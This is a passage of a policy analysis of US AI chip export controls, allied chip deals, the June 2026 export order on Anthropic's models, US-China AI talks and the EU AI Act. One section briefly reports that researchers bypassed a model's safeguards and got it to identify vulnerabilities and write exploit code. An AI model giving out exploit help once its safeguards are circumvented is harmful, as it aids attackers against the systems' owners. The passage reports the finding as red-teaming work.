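The forecast depends on two uncertain conditions. First, China would have to produce advanced chips in very large numbers, but even in Epoch AI's most favourable projection, Huawei remains far behind Nvidia in 2030. Second, the United States would have to fail to expand its electricity supply, although five years is long enough to install many turbines, solar farms and batteries if regulators and local governments allow them.

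Large chip sales would let China use its power advantage much sooner. Three million H200s, the number in McGuire's hypothetical, would need roughly four gigawatts including cooling, which China's grid could easily supply. The United States would lose little by exporting chips that American customers cannot yet power, as supporters of sales could argue, but only if no customer in another friendly country had power for them.

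## How trusted-partner regimes treat allies and how allies respond

Most countries that want advanced AI chips are neither rivals nor suppliers of the United States, which has to decide which of them may buy chips, how many, and what they must promise in return. A chip sold to a third country may reach China through resale or rental, but a refusal may send the buyer to another supplier. Trusted-partner regimes are meant to prevent both by giving selected countries or companies easier access in exchange for security commitments. Since 2025, American policy has moved from a single published global scheme to separate deals and orders, which have offered some partners more chips but less certainty.

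### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most systematic scheme was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published it days before leaving office. It divided countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 close allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands | No national cap |
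| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore, Poland and the Gulf states | National cap of 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

The cap for a middle-tier country works out at

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

A government could roughly double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the cap.

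Larger projects needed an approved operator. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Bureau of Industry and Security split its existing data-centre approval into two types. Companies based in the United States or a top-tier country could apply for a universal approval. It let them build in many countries without a licence for each shipment, provided they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for a national approval, which would have allowed it about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. Both types of operator had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and reporting.

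The rule also covered model weights, the parameters of a trained model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, exporters would need permission to send many countries the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The requirement extended to some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It left out open-weight models, because anyone can already download them.

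Allies in the middle tier objected. The rule split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. The Trump administration made the same complaint, saying the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as the risk-intelligence company Kharon reports. It also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and promised a simpler one. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Companies were due to start complying two days later, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Nobody therefore knows whether the caps would have held or the security standards would have spread.

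### Eighteen months without a replacement

The announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, so exporters had to judge for themselves how much of it still mattered. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China, and the rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When officials stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed too, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to confirm that it had not.

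*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that the bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later. The formal repeal came only with the November rule on rented compute. Morrison Foerster notes that this rule removed the control on model weights but kept two parts of the old scheme: an exception for chip manufacturers, and American jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips wherever they are going.

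In the meantime, middle-tier countries could import chips without a national cap. By March 2026, ByteDance was working with a Malaysian cloud company, Aolani, on a project with about 36,000 B200 chips, according to a Reuters report cited by the Internet Governance Project. At 2.5 H100 equivalents per chip, that is about 90,000 H100s, nearly twice Malaysia's cap under the AI Diffusion Rule. An approved operator could have exceeded the cap, but only after accepting security conditions.

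The operators of such projects now also face some legal risk. Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies.

### Deals with the Gulf, the exports programme and Pax Silica

The Trump administration negotiated with individual governments and promoted American technology abroad instead of setting a general rule. The table summarises the main arrangements. Its sources are the two governments' announcements for the Gulf, President Trump's July 2025 order for the exports programme, and the founding declaration for Pax Silica.

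| Arrangement | Partners | Main obligations | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE partnership, May 2025 | United Arab Emirates | Finance American data centres at least as large as those at home; align security rules with American ones | Up to 35,000 GB300s approved for G42, an Abu Dhabi company, in November 2025 |
| Saudi AI partnership, November 2025 | Saudi Arabia | Meet security and reporting conditions | Up to 35,000 GB300s approved for Humain, a state-owned company |
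| American AI exports programme, July 2025 | Groups of companies that propose packages for particular countries | Offer chips, models, security and applications together; obey export controls | No set quantity |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Singapore, India and others | Cooperate on supply chains and protect sensitive technology | No set quantity |

Each Gulf approval allows one company two and a half times the computing power that the old AI Diffusion Rule cap allowed a whole country. At about 56,000 TPP each, 35,000 GB300s come to nearly 2 billion TPP. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would let the Emirates import as many as 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

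These figures are ceilings, and far fewer chips had been delivered at the last detailed count. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates and had licences for another 60,400. The first figure equals about 6,800 H100s if Microsoft converted its chips by peak speed. Gulf buyers still need licences, so Washington can slow deliveries if it thinks a partner has broken its promises.

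The exports programme mainly helps with financing. The Commerce Department selects packages from American-led groups of companies, and federal agencies can then support those packages with loans, guarantees and technical assistance. Selected packages still need any required export licence. The programme aims to win markets before Chinese suppliers do, which is closer to Jensen Huang's argument than to the logic of the AI Diffusion Rule.

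Pax Silica is a looser group for securing the supply of minerals, chips and computing infrastructure. India joined in February 2026. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) calls this a significant diplomatic win for Washington. India, Israel and Singapore were all in the middle tier a year earlier. Membership lets them take part in discussions but doesn't guarantee supply. Unlike Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, none of these arrangements makes access depend on how a country regulates frontier models.

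### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyberdefence.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing two of its models. The ban included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail,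 and that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a widely used model.

The flaw was a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. If the company is right, the order did not keep this particular ability out of China, but Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. Tech Policy Press notes that the letter was not public and that one unconfirmed report gave a different motive, a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

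The Commerce Department acted through a letter to a single company, the same kind of letter it had used to stop Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a power to block exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The department had advised companies for years that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

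The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, the department let a group of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, but not Anthropic's international partners. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

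By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt reports of safeguard failures, and computing power for joint research. Foreign governments had no part in these terms, although their citizens had lost access too.

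### How foreign users and governments reacted

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that researchers, companies and hospitals in Britain had been using a model that "got switched off by a foreign government", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that some businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. But the practical harm was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could fall back on older Claude models.

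The political effect was larger. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a "wake-up call" and used it to argue for French investment in AI (Euronews, 2026). President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight. Tom's Hardware reports similar concern from Canada and the Netherlands.

The European Commission was more restrained, saying it was assessing the practical impact. A spokesperson told Techstrong IT that talks with allies on the models would continue because both sides had an interest in tackling the risks. The Decoder found that European experts disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

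Even critics of the order disagreed about how much Europe had lost. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without models whose safeguards she considered too weak. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* answers that defenders need the strongest models to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. This argument is persuasive for large organisations with the staff to fix the vulnerabilities a model finds. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software, which organisations can fix without a frontier model.

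### European plans for independence

The European Commission proposed Europe's main plan, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, before the order. The package includes a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and targets €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software.

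According to Nolan, the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement, and any supplier could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

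More data centres would reduce Europe's reliance on foreign cloud companies, but not on American chips. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to stop the technology leaking. Ten months later, the European Commission was promoting sovereignty. Buying American chips is compatible with sovereignty if sovereignty means owning the data centres and controlling how people use them. Woodward and Rogoyski think many countries can achieve this, but that only a handful can train models at the leaders' pace.

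Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. A pool would make a large training run more affordable, but its members would still need US licences or exemptions for the chips.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on equipment

The Netherlands and Japan have more bargaining power than most partners because they make equipment that the United States cannot easily replace. After talks with Washington in early 2023, both introduced their own controls that year, without naming China as the target. Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands required them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines.

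In December 2024, the United States rewarded Japan and the Netherlands for having their own export controls by exempting equipment shipped from either country from a new rule that extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made tools. South Korea did not get an exemption. A government that writes its own controls can therefore keep American officials from deciding what its companies may sell. The Netherlands had made a similar choice in September 2024, when it took over licensing for two older ASML machines that the United States had begun to restrict a year earlier.

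Allies are still not fully aligned with American controls. The Internet Governance Project reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, almost five times what they were a decade earlier, while the American share fell from 23 to 9 per cent. Most of the growth came from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore. The drop in share is a poor measure of how much business allies have taken from American toolmakers. These figures imply that direct American sales rose from roughly $2.4 billion to $4.6 billion, and some equipment shipped from Singapore comes from American companies' factories there.

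A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies to adopt matching restrictions. Reuters has reported that Micron is a driving force behind the bill, which would deny its Chinese rival CXMT access to more foreign tools. Allies can reasonably suspect that the bill serves American companies as well as security.

### The countries named in November 2026

The November rule singled out Singapore and four other countries for licensing. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a two-tier market in Singapore, where the exemption for American-owned companies lets Amazon, Microsoft and Google import chips more easily than local rivals.

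A company's nationality is an imperfect test of security. ByteDance's cluster in Johor and the alleged Supermicro smuggling both involve American firms. Washington can investigate and punish American companies more easily, which is a reason to treat them differently. But the AI Diffusion Rule at least gave local companies a route to approval if they met published standards, whereas the November rule requires them to apply for a licence.

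Singapore responded cautiously and did not threaten to turn to other suppliers. Its ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials how to "facilitate trusted access" for Singaporean firms. Singapore is investigating false declarations about server purchases, and its home affairs ministry says American authorities gave little help despite repeated requests. If so, the United States penalised a partner for weak enforcement without giving it much help to improve.

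### Whether conditions spread standards or encourage independence

Supporters of conditional access can point to partners that changed their behaviour to keep receiving chips. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company sold its stakes in Chinese firms and began removing Huawei equipment. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or trans-ship American AI chips. But adopting a rule is easier than enforcing it, and Washington still put Malaysia on the November list 16 months later.

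The opposing claim, that controls push partners to seek independence, rests partly on history. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They expect the same to happen with AI, because no American promise of access can be fully credible. But a partner that wants independence can take many years to achieve it, and Galileo did not offer its first services until December 2016.

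The events of 2026 are weaker evidence for this claim than the speeches suggest. The European package came nine days before the order on Anthropic's models, and the European Parliament, Germany, France and the Netherlands had already begun replacing some American software. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. His view fits the record better than either claim alone, because the EU has promised to buy American chips and adopt American security rules while also paying for alternatives.

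How quickly partners can switch suppliers depends on what Washington restricts. They can sometimes switch AI models within days. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that the June order may push countries towards Chinese AI, and CEPA argues that customers in Europe and Asia are already looking for less erratic suppliers. China could stop releasing its best open-weight models, but nobody can recall a model that a customer has already downloaded, or remotely switch it off when it runs on the customer's own hardware.

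Chips are much harder to replace. Huawei cannot meet demand even at home, so a Gulf or European buyer that rejects American conditions has nowhere else to get comparable chips in quantity. Conditions on chips should therefore hold for several years, especially if partners know in advance what they must do to qualify. The June order gave foreign governments no such conditions to meet, and it restricted the product their companies can replace most easily.

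## Whether control of chips brings influence over international rules

Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 assume that the country with the best AI will attract allies and shape the rules they follow. Control of chips could help the United States do this in four ways:

- It could offer chips, or threaten to withhold them, to win agreement on AI rules.
- It could sell chips only to buyers that adopt certain rules.
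- If most of the world builds on American chips and models, other countries may adopt the technical standards that come with them.
- A long lead could let American developers slow down, test their models thoroughly and set an example for others.

So far the controls have brought the United States security promises from its partners, but very little agreement on how to make AI safe.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

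Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The September meeting produced the clearest results on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published almost the same wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese text. The White House version differs mainly in calling AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology.

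Neither text commits a government to test or delay a model. The dialogue exists to "exchange views". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed definition of an incident, a government could easily decide not to report one, especially if doing so would reveal what its best models can do.

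The leaders left even less in writing in November.

| Subject | Meeting | Where it appears | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | September | Both governments' written accounts | What the talks should produce |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Both governments' written accounts | Who staffs it and what triggers an alert |
| Keeping AI under human control | November | China's written account, as an appeal by Xi | Whether Trump made the same commitment |
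| Human involvement in military decisions | November | A television interview with Bessent | What counts as involvement |
| "Joint guardrails" | November | Trump's remarks | What the guardrails are |

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention weapons. Trump said the two sides needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

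Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither the United States nor China has explained how human control of military AI would work. It could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switches on a system that then picks its own targets. Even an officer who approves every strike can hardly judge the targets with only a few seconds to review a long list.

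President Biden obtained a narrower promise in November 2024, when he and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the agreement. Biden did not relax the chip controls in return, and his administration tightened them about two weeks later. China therefore seems willing to make limited promises about military AI when it shares the American interest, regardless of the chip controls.

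### Whether Washington traded chips for AI rules

China's account of the September outcomes mentions tariff cuts and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, but not chips. On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, the United States tightened its controls by issuing the rule on rented compute. The next day China's commerce ministry vowed countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met in Shenzhen.

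EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that that meeting brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line".

The controls do give Beijing a reason to keep talking. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate with friendly members of Trump's team before the Miami summit. *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026), which quotes her, also describes China's own leverage, its supply of critical minerals. China later extended its suspension of the ban on selling some of those minerals to the United States, even though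 it had threatened countermeasures.

The United States and China each mostly want the other to lift its export restrictions. The clearest trade involving chips came in July 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets. Chips helped the United States get magnets in that deal, but there is no comparable case of chips helping it get an AI safety rule.

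The US government has also shown little interest in seeking such rules. In September Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi's position is easier to take for a country that is behind, because limits on the most capable models would affect American developers first.

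According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators instead said that the United States wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI. The agreements are too vague to show which side had more leverage. Better evidence that chips work as leverage would be China accepting a demanding commitment, such as opening data centres to foreign inspectors, that it had refused until Washington offered it better chips.

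### Security conditions without safety conditions

Buyers have accepted American conditions, almost all of which concern security. Examples include G42's removal of Huawei equipment and Malaysia's export permits. These conditions help keep chips out of China and protect models from theft, but they do not require a government to test frontier models or approve large training runs.

American export rules give other countries no reason to adopt stricter AI safety rules. An H200 buyer in China must screen its customers, but it does not have to check whether a model trained on the chips could help someone make a biological weapon. Singapore and the other four countries named in the November rule would need the same licences even if they passed the world's strictest AI safety laws.

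Security rules have some safety value because they help keep a model's weights from thieves, who could remove its safeguards. But a developer can still train a dangerous model in a perfectly guarded data centre.

In one case, export controls led an American company to make specific safety promises. After the June order on its models, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to future models and prompt reports when safeguards failed. Officials could seek similar promises from foreign chip buyers by attaching conditions to licences. These conditions would be more credible if American law already imposed the same duties on domestic developers. They would affect only some buyers, since many data centres run models that other companies have trained.

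### Chinese open-weight models and the Jin study

Widely used technology can become a standard without any government requiring it. Developers write tools for the chips and models they already have, and newcomers copy the interfaces of those chips and models so the tools will work with their own products too. A standards body may later adopt a version of what most people already use. Nvidia's CUDA software became the usual way to program AI chips largely through this process. Critics fear the export controls will instead help Chinese technology spread.

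Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this in "forks", the copies developers make of projects on GitHub. Around the time of four American policy announcements, forks of language-model projects rose much more in the group they associate with China than in the American group.

The study classifies each fork by the hour someone made it, counting hours 0 to 17 as Chinese and hours 18 to 23 as American. GitHub records times in Universal Time, so a developer in Nairobi, Delhi or Berlin counts as Chinese for the whole working day, and one in New York counts as Chinese until early afternoon. These groups therefore do not separate Chinese developers from American ones, or Chinese projects from American ones.

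The Chinese group therefore covers 18 hours of the day and the American group only six. If forks rose worldwide by the same amount in every hour, the rise in the Chinese group would be

18 ÷ 6 = 3 times as large.

The measured rise was about 12 times as large, so the unequal hours do not explain all of it, but they make the ratio a poor measure of how differently Chinese and American developers reacted.

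The timing of the announcements causes further problems. One of the four was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking and research. The others were the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each, the study compares forks with their level in the week before. In October 2022 that week fell during China's National Day holiday, so forks would probably have risen anyway when people went back to work. DeepSeek's release of V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, gave developers another reason to copy language-model projects.

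Jin and colleagues partly deal with this by comparing language-model projects with other software. That should remove most of a holiday's effect, but not the effect of a popular new model. They found the widest difference around the controls that directly restricted compute, as one would expect if the controls mattered. They describe the rise only as "associated with" American policy, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim. A better test would use developers whose locations are known and check whether forks also rose in similar weeks without an announcement.

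The study also found that Chinese research on making AI more efficient grew relative to American research after the 2022 controls. It measured this by subtracting the number of American papers from the number of Chinese ones. That difference would grow even if efficiency research stayed the same share of China's fast-growing output, so the finding is weak evidence that Chinese researchers shifted toward efficiency.

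### Who uses Chinese models

The same study has stronger evidence that Chinese models have spread than evidence of why they spread. Researchers in China and the United States mention Chinese open models in the titles and abstracts of their papers at broadly similar rates. Researchers at American companies also mention them, although companies in both countries modestly prefer models from their own country.

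Whether developers adapt Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama more often varies with the model's size. At about 3 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues found 207 adapted versions of a Qwen model and 55 of a comparable Llama model. At 7 or 8 billion, they found 287 adapted versions of Llama and 33 of Qwen. These counts come from a leaderboard with data up to March 2025, so they exclude the strong Chinese models released since then.

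American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never mention Chinese models. Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies use Chinese models but avoid naming them for legal or political reasons. This is plausible, since the same companies discuss Chinese models in research papers. But American patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, so few that mention DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, would have appeared before the middle of 2026. The delay is a weaker explanation for the absence of Qwen, which is older. American companies may also experiment with Chinese models more than they build products on them.

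The GitHub data don't measure how widely developing countries use Chinese models, because they contain only two groups, "Chinese" and American. Forks of several leading models, including DeepSeek's, kept growing for longer in the "Chinese" group, and some of that growth could have come from India or Africa. Developers there have good reasons to choose an open Chinese model, since it is free to download and they don't need a foreign company's continuing permission to use it.

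Even if Chinese models were widely used, China would have limited control over how people use them. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and in the study's data the best versions made by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the official releases. A government that runs Qwen on its own servers can remove restrictions that Alibaba built in and add its own. China is more likely to gain influence over technical choices, such as which chips and software tools work best with popular models. This is an aim in its policy documents, which link open models to technical standards and common interfaces.

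Competition from open models may also be affecting American policy. Nvidia and other technology companies argued in 2026 that American leadership depends partly on widely used open models, and the US Department of Energy has started an open-model programme for scientific research.

### Whether the lead has made developers more cautious

The best example of a lead providing time for safety is from April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Anthropic's June model at hacking. Those companies therefore had at most about seven months to prepare before attackers could freely download a model of similar ability. That is enough time to fix many serious flaws, but not to replace every old system.

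A general slowdown is harder to find. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September call for slower AI development. Also in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in safety tests. But leading companies still released stronger models within months, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both in November.

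The chip controls deserve only limited credit for that delay. A company can more easily postpone a release when Chinese rivals are behind, but its closest competitors are American companies with access to the same chips. The September calls also came two months after Kimi K3 made the American lead look unusually small. Amodei said he was concerned about how fast AI was improving, so a comfortable lead over China does not seem to have prompted the call.

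A required pause would use the lead more deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. One such wait would fit within a lead of four to eight months. Repeated waits could use it up, unless Chinese developers also slowed down or the chip controls kept them from catching up.

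The US government has drawn a different conclusion from the American lead. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. If the lead is the main safety measure, any delay that shortens it looks like a risk.

### China's partnerships, the UN and standards bodies

China is trying to gain influence without controlling the best chips. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Such partnerships can win goodwill and introduce officials to Chinese technology, but they do not by themselves oblige anyone to follow Chinese rules.

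American control of chips has made little visible difference at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both are non-binding and passed without a vote, each with more than 100 countries as sponsors.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses research and the dialogue lets governments compare policies, but neither can restrict a company or a model. Both suit China's preference for the UN as the main forum, but they give China no direct power over American developers.

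Technical standards can have more practical effect. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission write AI standards through a joint committee, and the American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. Each participating country has one vote, however many chips it makes or owns. Countries with large AI industries still have an advantage because they can send more engineers to draft proposals and attend meetings.

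Chip controls do not give the United States a veto over international AI standards or their adoption into law. These standards are voluntary at first. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI systems. A standard becomes harder to ignore when large customers demand it or a government writes it into law. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, so a document drafted by a few dozen specialists can shape the law in countries that took little part in writing it.

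### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has the most far-reaching binding rules for frontier models, although it makes few of these models or the chips they run on. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them for serious dangers, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

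Europe's influence comes from its market. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code in 2025 that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act if it offers models in Europe. Europe buys most of its advanced AI chips from the United States, yet it is setting model safety rules for American companies.

The Act also measures compute without controlling who gets it. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek V4 Pro's main training run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, though further training could take the total above it. If Chinese developers keep finding ways to build strong models with less compute, more of those models will fall below the threshold. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk if its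 capabilities justify it, but it then has to assess the model instead of just counting operations.

Market power has limits too. A company can keep a model out of Europe if it thinks the rules are too burdensome, and the June order on Anthropic's models showed that the US government can cut off foreign users even if the company wants to serve them. European rules also have little effect on an open-weight model that someone downloads and runs outside the EU.
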